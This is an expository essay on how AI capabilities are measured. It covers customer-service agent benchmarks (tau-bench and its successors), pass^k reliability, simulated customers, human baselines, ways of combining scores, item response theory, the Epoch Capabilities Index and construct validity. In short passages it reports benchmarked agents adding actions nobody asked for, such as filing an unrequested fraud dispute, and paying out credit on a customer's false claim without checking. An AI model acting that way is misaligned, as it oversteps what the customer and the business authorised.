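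School problems rarely contain pointless information, so a reader may reasonably assume that the small kiwis are there for a reason. Some people would probably subtract them too, and without a human baseline it is hard to say how bad the models' mistake was. In 2025 Meghana Rajeev and colleagues tested additions that were clearly irrelevant. They found that adding the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives to a mathematics problem more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer from some reasoning models. For a model that rarely errs, doubling might mean going from 2 per cent to 4, which would matter more in a pharmacy than in a maths test.

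In a good test, only half of the added details should change the right answer, and their position or wording shouldn't reveal which ones do.

### Following a policy through a conversation

At work, the detail that matters may be in a rulebook, a customer's record, or something the customer said ten minutes ago. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), developed at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, tests AI agents in this situation. The agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or flights. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

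In one of the shop tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per order, which she doesn't know. Her instructions are to ask how much each choice would save and then take the one that saves more. The agent has to notice the rule, tell her the two amounts ($54.04 for the return and $41.64 for the exchange), and return the bottle without exchanging anything.

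At the end, software compares the database with the only correct outcome and checks that the agent's messages contain the required figures. This is quick and avoids disputes about whether the agent was helpful, but it can pass an agent that broke the rules. For example, the policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before making a return, yet the final database is the same whether or not the agent asked.

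Yao and colleagues tested how much the policy mattered by removing it. The score of GPT-4o, the best model at the time, fell only from 61.2 to 56.8 per cent on the shop tasks, but from 33.2 to 10.8 per cent on the airline tasks. The shop's rules are close to common sense, so an agent can do well without reading them. An agent can't use common sense to work out the airline's baggage allowance, which depends on the passenger's membership tier and cabin. The airline score is therefore much better evidence that an agent can apply a policy.

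Of 36 shop tasks that GPT-4o failed through its own fault, about a quarter failed because it made the wrong decision about what to do. For example, under the policy, the exchange tool works only once per order, so the agent should collect all the items first. GPT-4o exchanged one item straight away and then couldn't exchange the other.

### Succeeding every time

An average score conceals how often an agent would fail the same customer on a different day. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that *k* independent tries at a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time on every task, its chance of four successes in a row is

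0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41, or 41 per cent

Programmers often use a more lenient measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. The same agent scores 99.8 per cent with four tries. This measure is useful when someone can check several programs and keep one that works, but if the agent wrongly cancels a customer's flight, it doesn't help the customer that the other three tries would have succeeded.

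To estimate pass^k for one task, a tester runs the task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. The estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* runs. With eight runs, six successes and *k* = 4, this is 15 ÷ 70, or about 21 per cent.

The figure of 41 per cent applies if all tasks are equally hard. An agent that always succeeds on 80 tasks out of 100 and never on the other 20 has the same average, but its pass^4 is 80 per cent. The table shows that real agents are somewhere between the two. Its last column shows what pass^k would have been if each agent had the same chance of success on every task. The bank tasks come from a later and harder version of the benchmark.

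| Agent and tasks | One try | Several in a row | If all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shop (2024) | 61.2% | under 25% (eight tries) | 2% |
| GPT-5.2, bank (March 2026) | 25.5% | 9.3% (four tries) | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5, bank (later in 2026) | 37.4% | 20.6% (four tries) | 2% |

All three agents were much more consistent than the last column suggests, so their failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks. This is useful to companies that can recognise those tasks in advance and give them to people. It is less reassuring for companies that can't, since even GPT-5.5 could do only about a fifth of the bank's tasks four times in a row.

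### Rules that nobody hands over

Sierra's researchers made the benchmark harder in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) by adding a telephone company whose customers have to do some of the work. For example, the agent can't switch off aeroplane mode on a customer's phone, so it has to talk the customer through it. Success was about 20 percentage points lower when the agent had to guide a customer than when it controlled everything itself. This comparison separates the difficulty of finding a fix from the difficulty of explaining it, much as matched puzzles separate algebra from vision.

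*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek et al., 2026) makes a bigger change with its bank tasks, replacing the single policy with 698 documents on accounts, cards, fees and internal procedures. A task requires about 19 of them on average, and some of the agent's tools are mentioned only in these documents. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the bank to freeze a card, but under the rules for that card and given its recent transactions, the agent has to cancel it instead. In another, a customer wants to dispute a payment and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending, so the agent should request the increase first, but many agents handled the requests in the order the customer gave them.

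Some agents also believed customers too readily. In one task, the customer says all the disputes have been approved, although the bank's system shows that one is still under review. Many agents paid out the credit without checking. Unwarranted assumptions and inefficient searches were more common, accounting for about 23 per cent of failures. For example, when a customer asked which account had the best referral bonus, many agents assumed she meant credit cards.

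Without the documents, the average score fell to about 2 per cent, so these tasks can't be done with common sense alone. When agents were given exactly the documents they needed, the best score rose only to 39.7 per cent (Claude Opus 4.5), so much of the difficulty is in applying the rules rather than finding them.

Shi and colleagues also tried putting all 698 documents in the prompt, in effect a very large version of the irrelevant-detail test. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each scored about 33 per cent with only the necessary documents, but the best result with the whole collection was about 12 per cent. The correct answers were the same in both cases, though the length of the extra material may have hurt scores as much as its irrelevance.

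Scores have risen since then. In Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, an update on the benchmark, GPT-5.5 leads with 37.4 per cent. The *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which reports Artificial Analysis' own runs, lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3 per cent, Grok 4.6 at 50.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5. It does not report pass^k, so it is unclear whether these models are also more reliable. Sierra reports that leading models routinely score above 80 per cent on the older shop, airline and telephone tasks.

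According to the update, the better agents search the documents again when the conversation changes direction, for example when a customer says halfway through that this is a medical emergency, while weaker agents search once and stick to their first plan. The better agents also stop once they have done what was asked. Many models carry out the right steps and then add something nobody asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a request for a new card.

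These scores depend on a correct answer key, but some older tasks listed the wrong actions as correct. In *τ³-Bench*, Sierra announced corrections to the older tasks, many of them prompted by an audit at Amazon. Separately, Princeton researchers removed one agent's results from their *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard after finding test items among the examples it had been given.

### The same requests by telephone

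Perception matters again when customers call instead of typing. The τ³ release includes a voice version of the benchmark, in which callers have accents, bad connections and background noise, and interrupt the agent.

| Set-up | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Text, with step-by-step reasoning | about 85% |
| Text, without reasoning | about 54% |
| Voice, clear audio and no interruptions | 31 to 51% |
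| Voice, realistic conditions | 26 to 38% |

The large difference between the first and last rows is misleading because the best text models reason at length before they reply and the voice models don't. Comparing the second and third rows gives a better idea of how much speech itself lowers performance. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of noise and interruptions.

If a voice agent mishears one letter in a name or confirmation code, it may be unable to identify the caller, and then it can't do anything else. A low score may therefore reveal almost nothing about how well the agent applies the policy. Barres wrote in May 2026 that voice agents had closed most of the gap with non-reasoning text models in about eight months.

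### What scripted customers and policies leave out

Simulated customers are cheap, available at any hour and able to repeat the same conversation many times, but they behave differently from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated customers with 451 people on the 165 original shop and airline tasks. The simulated customers were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when things went wrong.

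That can remove what a task is meant to test. In an example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), the customer volunteers a phone number before the agent asks for it, so the agent gets full marks without working out what it needed to know.

The agent's score also depends on which model simulates the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that this choice changed scores on the shop tasks by up to 9 percentage points. They also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for comparison with the simulated customers. Simulation underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. It was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a company that relied on it could misjudge how well its agent serves them.

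The bank's customers are also mostly honest. *FraudBench* (2026) tests banking agents on callers who try to trick them, where the right response may be to refuse or to transfer the call. An agent that learned from the ordinary tasks to treat completing the request as success could do badly on these calls.

The policies are artificial in a more basic way. Yao and colleagues rewrote each customer's instructions until the policy permitted only one outcome, because the software couldn't otherwise have marked the task. Real rulebooks contain contradictions, go out of date and leave some situations uncovered. If a shop accepts returns for 30 days and a customer asks on day 32 because she has been in hospital, a sensible employee might make an exception or ask a manager. An employee who had heard three such stories that morning might want proof. These decisions depend on context more than almost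 anything in the benchmark, but its scoring method can't assess them.

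## Comparing systems with people and combining the scores

An agent that completes 51 per cent of a simulated bank's tasks might be better or worse than a trained clerk, and testers can find out only by giving people the same tasks. To judge whether a system is at human level, they have to make this comparison for every ability on their list, then decide whether to combine the results into one score.

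### DeepMind's protocol

Burnell and colleagues propose three stages:

1. Test the system on private tasks that each target one ability. The tasks should range from easy for people to very hard, and an independent third party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school (high school in the United States). They get the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools as the system.
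3. For each of the ten faculties, calculate what percentage of these people the system outperformed.

The education requirement is a compromise. Burnell and colleagues want to capture the full range of human ability, but they also want to predict real-world performance, which often requires knowledge people gain by adulthood and through schooling.

In their view, a system has a significant weakness if it scores below the sample's median on any faculty. A system above the median on all ten can match at least half of the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in it. They considered requiring the system to equal the best person on every faculty, but the uncertainty in a maximum is difficult to estimate.

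The middle standard is hard to meet, because few people are above the median on every faculty. If the ten faculties all correlate at 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, only one person in 11 is above the median on all ten. The other ten each have at least one "significant weakness". A system just above the median on every faculty would therefore have a more even profile than most of the people it was compared with.

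The size of the human sample also matters. If a system outperforms 50 people out of 100, its true position in the population could easily be anywhere from the 40th to the 60th percentile. The card-sorting studies by Hao and colleagues and by Haznitrama and colleagues had 30 and 11 human participants, enough to show that a model is roughly in the human range but far too few to identify the 99th percentile. Burnell and colleagues add three sources of uncertainty in the system's score: poor tasks, tasks that don't isolate the intended ability, and AI systems' tendency to give different answers to the same question.

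### Which people, and with which tools

GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam fell from about the 90th to about the 48th when Martínez changed the comparison group. The choice of group also matters on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results, lists human scores of about 65 per cent for specialists in their own field and 34 per cent for experts in other fields. A model that scored 50 per cent would be well above the experts from other fields but well below the specialists.

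GPT-5 scores 89 per cent in the same listing, higher than both groups, but the comparison is flawed because the human figures come from a larger set of questions than the 198 the models answered. The designers chose this subset, called Diamond, partly because specialists got the questions right and most non-specialists got them wrong. Specialists would therefore probably score above 65 per cent on Diamond, and non-specialists below 34.

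A group of experts can also set a standard that no individual could meet. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions on more than 100 subjects. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that human experts score around 90 per cent, while the best model had reached 48.4 per cent by February 2026. Nobody is an expert in 100 subjects, so the 90 per cent must describe many specialists who each answered questions in their own field. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly reject this kind of standard because they want to compare a system with one well-educated person, not with the combined knowledge of all well-educated people.

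The tools allowed can affect a comparison between a system and people as much as the choice of people does. Suppose a system scores 70 per cent on a history test from memory and 86 per cent with internet search. The table gives invented scores for three groups of people.

| Typical person in the group | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 40% | 80% |
| Well-educated adult | 60% | 88% |
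| Historian | 84% | 95% |

If nobody can search, the system beats the first two groups. If everybody can, it beats only the median adult. If the system can search and the people can't, it beats even the historians. Burnell and colleagues rule out the last comparison by requiring that people get any tools the system is expected to use. But the same tools don't always help everyone equally. The non-specialists who took GPQA could search the web freely and spent over half an hour on each question on average, but still scored not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

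### Floors and ceilings

A test has a floor effect when it is so hard that nearly everyone scores close to zero, and a ceiling effect when it is so easy that nearly everyone gets full marks. In both cases, the test can't distinguish stronger people or systems from weaker ones. A ceiling effect among AI systems is called saturation.

ARC-AGI-3 showed a floor effect at launch, when every leading model scored below 1 per cent. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* lists Claude Opus 4.6 third in the launch scores with 0.25 per cent, just behind GPT-5.4 with 0.26. Opus 4.6 moved to first place when the ARC Prize Foundation revised its scoring rules, so the ranking is not good evidence of which model was better.

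Percentiles exaggerate both effects. Suppose 95 people out of 100 answer all 20 questions on an easy test correctly. A system that gets 19 right outscores at most five people, so one mistake puts it at the 5th percentile or lower. On a test so hard that 90 of the 100 people score zero, one right answer puts the system at the 90th percentile or higher.

Burnell and colleagues deal with this by asking for tasks of varied difficulty, but varying the difficulty makes the results noisier unless the designers write more questions. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that 1,000 questions of similar difficulty measure ability precisely within a narrow range, while 1,000 questions of very different difficulty cover a wide range with only a few questions at each level.

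Some ceilings are deliberate. Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 ten out of ten for mathematics and describe its ability as exceptional, but a better mathematician would also get ten. The cap makes sense for judging whether a system has reached human level, because it stops superhuman arithmetic from making up for poor hearing. It also means that the score can't show progress beyond that level.

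### Grading without a human sample

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, give examples, and have graders judge by hand whether a system can do them, instead of recruiting a sample of people. Graders can use the best tests available, so the standard remains usable when one dataset becomes too easy. They can also rephrase the questions, which makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the test. A high score on a particular dataset usually counts as necessary but not sufficient for passing a task.

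The drawback is that nobody knows how people would score. The sample questions ask for the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the solution to an equation containing an integral. Plenty of graduates would miss at least one of these. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a score of 100 per cent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a degree. GPT-5's 57 per cent is closer to a typical graduate's level than it appears if that graduate would score 75 per cent, but not if they would score 95.

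*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, rates this one highly for specifying its reference group and for using population norms. The credit for the reference group is fair, but the credit for the norms is too generous, because norms apply only to the test that the norming sample took. The paper also notes that the definition leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough.

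Hand grading also leaves room for disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues expect other people to make their own estimates and let readers decide whether the grading is reasonable. Their own score for GPT-5 fell from 58 per cent in the first version of the paper to 57 in the current one. A one-point difference hardly matters to an average, but it can matter a great deal under other ways of combining the scores.

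The work is also slow. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although several newer generations of models had come out. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still took its machine scores from their original table. The 57 per cent is therefore the score of a model from August 2025 and is not a measure of AI today.

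### From ten scores to one

GPT-5's marks out of ten, in the order of the CHC-based list, are 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3. The zero is for long-term memory storage. The marks add up to 57 out of 100, which is also the arithmetic mean of the ten percentages.

An arithmetic mean allows a strength to compensate fully for a weakness. Other averages allow less compensation, and most of the familiar ones belong to a family called generalised means. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and an exponent *p*, the formula is

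Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary mean. With *p* = 0.5, we take the square root of each score, average the roots and square the result. The square roots of GPT-5's scores average 2.215, and squaring that gives 4.9 out of ten, or 49 per cent. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, but as *p* approaches zero the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

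The table applies these rules to GPT-5 and to two simpler systems with two abilities each.

| Rule | Exponent | Scores of 50 and 50 | Scores of 90 and 10 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 50% | 50% | 57% |
| Generalised mean | 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 49% |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 50% | 30% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 50% | 18% | 0% |
| Minimum | −∞ | 50% | 10% | 0% |

The even system scores 50 per cent under every rule, while the uneven one scores between 10 and 50 per cent, depending on the rule. GPT-5 drops to zero at the geometric mean because one of its ten scores is zero, which makes their product zero.

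None of these rules is correct for every purpose. Someone who forgets everything overnight can still mark a stack of exam papers in an afternoon, so an average that lets strong abilities offset weak ones may describe that job well enough. The same person couldn't run a building project, where one missing ability ruins the work, so the lowest score is a better guide. A battery meant to cover all human work includes both kinds of job.

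### The coherence measure

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) averages over a range of exponents instead of choosing one. It calculates the generalised mean of a system's ability scores for every exponent from −1 to 1, and the average of the results is the system's final score. If a system scores the same on every ability, its final score equals its ordinary average. GPT-5 scores 24 per cent on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7 per cent. Fourati used the 58 per cent version of GPT-5's profile, and the current version gives about 23 per cent.

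He penalises unevenness on the grounds that abilities depend on one another. Poor working memory limits reasoning, for instance, and a machine is often limited by its weakest component. This is a good objection to the arithmetic mean, and Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar comparison with an engine themselves.

The treatment of zeros is more troublesome. A true zero would make the curve zero for half of the exponents, from −1 to 0, so Fourati replaces any zero with one millionth. The tenth root of a millionth is about 0.25, so a zero among ten abilities multiplies the geometric mean by 0.25 instead of making it zero. His table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent, although his text describes it as near zero. That figure depends on the arbitrary choice of replacement value. One thousandth would give 31 per cent, and one trillionth would give 4 per cent. The figure also depends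 on the scale, since 16 per cent assumes that full marks count as 1. If they count as 100, as in the paper's own formula, replacing zeros with one millionth gives 10 per cent.

This has little effect on the final score, which for the current profile is about 22 per cent with true zeros and 23 per cent with the floor. Small changes to the profile itself have a much larger effect, as these recalculated scores show.

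| GPT-5's profile | Arithmetic mean | Coherence measure |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 57% | 23% |
| With one mark out of ten for memory storage | 58% | 48% |
| With three marks for memory storage | 60% | 54% |
| With memory storage and retrieval combined into one ability, scored 2 out of 10 | 61% | 54% |

The third row is similar to a hypothetical "GPT-6" that Fourati uses to show how much a modest improvement in the weakest ability can help. The second row reflects less well on the measure, because GPT-5's coherence score would have doubled if a more generous grader had given it a single mark for memory storage. The last row keeps the model the same and only divides the abilities differently, much as Burnell and colleagues do when they treat memory as one faculty.

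Dividing the abilities more finely has the opposite effect. When Fourati takes geometric means within each ability, GPT-5's hearing score falls from 60 per cent to nearly zero, because it got no marks for speech sounds, rhythm or musical judgement. He takes this as a sign that 24 per cent is still optimistic, but it could equally mean that a sufficiently detailed list would bring almost any system, and perhaps most people, close to zero.

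Fourati also points out that 24 per cent is closer than 58 per cent to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10 to 18 per cent depending on the version. But the percentage of puzzles solved and the percentage of human ability are different quantities, so their closeness may be a coincidence. Opus 5 has since solved 90.4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, but this does not mean that its abilities are 90 per cent coherent.

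### Item response theory

All of these rules start from percentages, which depend on how hard the questions were. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* recommends this kind of model for AI evaluation, on the grounds that average accuracy gives little information about why a system succeeds or where it will fail.

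In a common version, the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *θ* (theta) is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and when they are equal, the chance of success is 50 per cent. The table gives the chances for a system with an ability of 1.

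| Question | Difficulty | Chance if *a* = 1 | Chance if *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 88% | 98% |
| Medium | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Hard | 3 | 12% | 2% |

In practice, the tester knows only which answers were right, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that would make those answers most likely. The simplest version, called the Rasch model, gives every question the same discrimination. EUROCONTROL, the European air-traffic organisation, uses this model to check that candidates and questions in its English test for aviation staff fit on one scale.

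The formula also explains floor and ceiling effects. The information one answer provides about ability is proportional to P × (1 − P). This product is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50 per cent but only about 0.02 when it is 98 per cent, so one question of the right difficulty provides as much information as about 13 that are far too easy.

Burnell and colleagues suggest using item response theory to calculate each faculty's score. The theory assumes that a single ability determines performance on all the questions in the model, an assumption that matters a great deal for AI. This is plausible for a set of vocabulary questions. But if half of the questions are about vocabulary and half are about pictures, a system that is excellent at the first half and terrible at the second gets a middling ability estimate that doesn't describe its performance on either.

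### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, applies much the same mathematics to whole benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, equivalent to *b* and *a*, and the formula predicts a model's score on the benchmark instead of its chance of answering one question correctly.

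This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | not tested | 73% | 4 |

Model A scores 50 per cent on the easier benchmark, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty, which is 0. Model B scores 88 per cent, which puts its ability 2 units higher, at 2. B scores only 27 per cent on the harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 1 unit above B's ability, at 3. Model C scores 73 per cent there, which puts its ability 1 unit above the difficulty, at 4. The formula predicts that C would score 98 per cent on the easier benchmark and A 5 per cent on the harder one. Only Model B links the two benchmarks, so an error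 in either of its scores would also affect the estimate for C. Epoch AI has many more models and benchmarks to link, though it says its coverage of smaller models is patchier.

The units of ability are arbitrary, so the index needs two fixed points, as the Celsius scale does. In a comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, one of the index's developers explains that they set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because both fixed points are AI models, a score of 130 is unrelated to an IQ of 130, and no score marks the level of an average adult, an expert or AGI.

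Epoch AI's table from the start of September 2026, just before GPT-6 Astra came out, includes these models:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
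| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Fable 5 had the highest score, but the gaps between the last four models are much smaller than the intervals, so their order is uncertain. The longer trend is clearer. The best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

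An ECI score means little until it is converted back into benchmark scores. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of about 142 scored 78 per cent on a mock version of an American school mathematics competition and 19 per cent on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. According to Epoch AI, a small gain in ECI raises scores a lot on a benchmark with a steep curve, which will probably saturate soon, but only a little on one with a shallow curve.

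Equal steps on the index may not be equal steps in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares them with IQ points, because a statistical model sets the size of both. It also suggests that the faster growth since 2024 could partly be an artefact of measurement, because the benchmarks are not independent of the models. These problems don't undermine the ranking of models that are far apart, but they are a reason for caution about claims that depend on the shape of the curve, such as that progress has doubled in speed.

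Epoch AI could in principle place people on the scale by testing a sample of them on several of the benchmarks. But people and models find different things hard. A person who can spot the missing straps on a backpack but can't do research mathematics would score well on benchmarks where models struggle and badly on those where models excel, so a single ability estimate would fit that person poorly.

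### One number or a profile

Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether a single general factor underlies people's abilities. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compares that debate with the one over general intelligence in AI, and observes that AI researchers have largely ignored the older literature. A single number is a reasonable summary if abilities rise and fall together. It also prevents a company from advertising only its model's three best abilities out of ten. An index like the ECI is hard to replace for following a trend over several years, because most individual benchmarks saturate in that time.

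A total score is a poor way to decide whether a system has reached human level. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the problem with their own total. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none for long-term memory storage would score 90 per cent, yet it would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

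A stricter formula doesn't remove the problem. The coherence measure would give this system about 38 per cent, which is at least low enough to show that something is wrong, but a system that scored 38 per cent on every one of the ten abilities would get the same result. An employer would need the profile of separate scores to distinguish a system that does outstanding work when briefed every day from one that isn't much good at anything.

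A profile can also show which abilities nobody has tested. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* describes how two organisations judged Astra after its release. Forrester, a research firm, assessed it on learning, collaboration and building tools, and classed it as an early form of competent AGI. The AGI Society concluded that the published evidence wasn't enough to support such a claim. Its review separates direct tests of Astra from estimates and from results for earlier systems, and it lists abilities for which it found no comparable test. A profile can leave these blank. Leaving them out of an average means assuming that Astra is as good at them as at everything else, and scoring them as zero means assuming that it can't do them at all.

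## Whether a test measures the ability it is named after

A cognitive profile is informative only to the extent that its tests measure the abilities they are named after. If a "reasoning" test mainly measures practice at school arithmetic, a high score will mislead anyone who wants the system to find the flaw in a contract. Psychologists had this problem with tests of people long before language models existed, and they worked out what kinds of evidence justify a test's label.

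### How psychologists argue for validity

Anxiety can't be measured directly, which makes an anxiety test hard to check. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed checking such a test against a theory. If the theory predicts that anxious people perform worse under time pressure, people who score high on the test should do so. If they don't, either the test or the theory is wrong, and testing further predictions helps to show which.

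Cronbach and Meehl held that psychologists validate an inference from a score, not the test itself. A spelling test score can be good evidence that someone spells well but poor evidence that they are clever, so it makes little sense to call the test valid without saying what is being concluded from the score.

Samuel Messick, who worked on educational tests in the United States, treated validity as a single overall judgement about whether the evidence justifies interpreting and using scores in a particular way. He described two common faults in tests. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out part of the ability, as a driving test does if it takes place only on empty roads. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores also depend on something other than the ability, for example if the driving test's instructions are in a language that some candidates barely read.

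Michael Kane's approach is to write out every step from the answers to the final decision and look for the weakest. For the driving test, the steps are:

1. **Scoring.** The examiner's marks reflect what the candidate did.
2. **Generalisation.** The candidate would get a similar result on another day with another examiner.
3. **Extrapolation.** Driving in the test resembles ordinary driving.
4. **Decision.** Someone who drives this well should have a licence.

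Consistent results support only the generalisation step, since a test can mislead in the same way every time. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise states that reliability, the consistency of scores, is necessary but not sufficient for high validity.

### GSM8K as a test of reasoning

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 word problems in school arithmetic that OpenAI researchers published in 2021. In one, a family has 180 children, with five boys for every seven girls, and the boys share $3,900. There are 75 boys, so each gets $52. The designers recommended the problems for testing the "informal reasoning ability" of language models, and many people have since treated the score as a measure of reasoning in general.

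GSM8K problems require the solver to choose suitable operations and work through several steps. They don't require inferring a rule from examples, finding the cause of a fault, or noticing that an argument is circular. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) judges GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics, but calls for more clarity when people also interpret scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

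A reasoning test measures reasoning only if the solver reaches the answers by reasoning. Psychologists study how people reach their answers by asking them to think aloud and by analysing their mistakes. A model's written steps are weaker evidence, because a model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

A model can also reason soundly and still get a problem wrong because of an unrelated weakness. GSM8K's designers gave their model a calculator so that arithmetic slips wouldn't count as failures to reason. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model submit an expression, such as 3,900 ÷ (180 × 5/12), for the scoring software to evaluate. They also report that models do significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because of contamination. In GSM-Symbolic, an irrelevant remark that five kiwis were small led some models to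 subtract them, which is further evidence that models sometimes follow the usual pattern of a school problem without working out what it means.

Scores on a reasoning test should correlate with scores on other reasoning tests, which psychologists call convergent validity, and less strongly with scores on tests of other abilities, which they call discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks that correlate no better with each other than with a geography quiz. These benchmarks would be poor evidence for a separate mathematical ability, even if models could solve the problems.

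Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, provide the data to check GSM8K. They sorted 12 tests into four human abilities and calculated the correlations across 591 language models. The version in the journal *Intelligence* uses results from March 2024.

| Test | Ability it was meant to measure | Correlation with GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
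| Elementary mathematics problems | Reasoning | 0.62 |
| HellaSwag | Reasoning | 0.58 |
| Statistics, algebra and econometrics | Mathematical knowledge | 0.80 |
| Medicine and health | Specialist knowledge | 0.75 |
| Law, business ethics and philosophy | Specialist knowledge | 0.73 |
| US history passages | Reading | 0.67 |

GSM8K agrees better with a test of medical knowledge than with either of the other reasoning tests. Part of the reason is that the elementary mathematics test has only 51 questions, so luck affects its scores more and lowers its correlations. Psychologists correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities:

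- elementary mathematics: 0.62 ÷ √(0.99 × 0.74) = 0.72
- medicine and health: 0.75 ÷ √(0.99 × 0.97) = 0.77

The correction only narrows the gap. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a short scene, fits the reasoning label even worse. It correlates at 0.95 with WinoGrande, which Ilić and Gignac classed as a reading test, but at only 0.45 with the elementary mathematics problems.

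Half of these models scored below 9 per cent on GSM8K, so the correlations may not hold for better ones. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* covers 39 models, 19 of which have complete scores on five benchmarks and are mostly stronger than these. After removing the general improvement over time, the paper gives a correlation of 0.90 between GSM8K and HumanEval, a programming test, but only 0.47 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The evidence supports calling GSM8K a test of school mathematics, but not treating the score as a measure of one reasoning ability that a model would also use in science or law.

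### What designers report about their own tests

Bean and colleagues examined how often designers supply this kind of evidence. They began with 46,114 papers from three machine-learning conferences (2018 to 2024) and three language-processing conferences (2020 to 2024). A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models, and answered the same questions about each.

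| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability being measured | 78.2% |
| Used a contested definition (among those with one) | 47.8% |
| Relied only on convenience samples | 12.3% |
| Used convenience samples for some of the tasks | 27.0% |
| Used a statistical test or estimated uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

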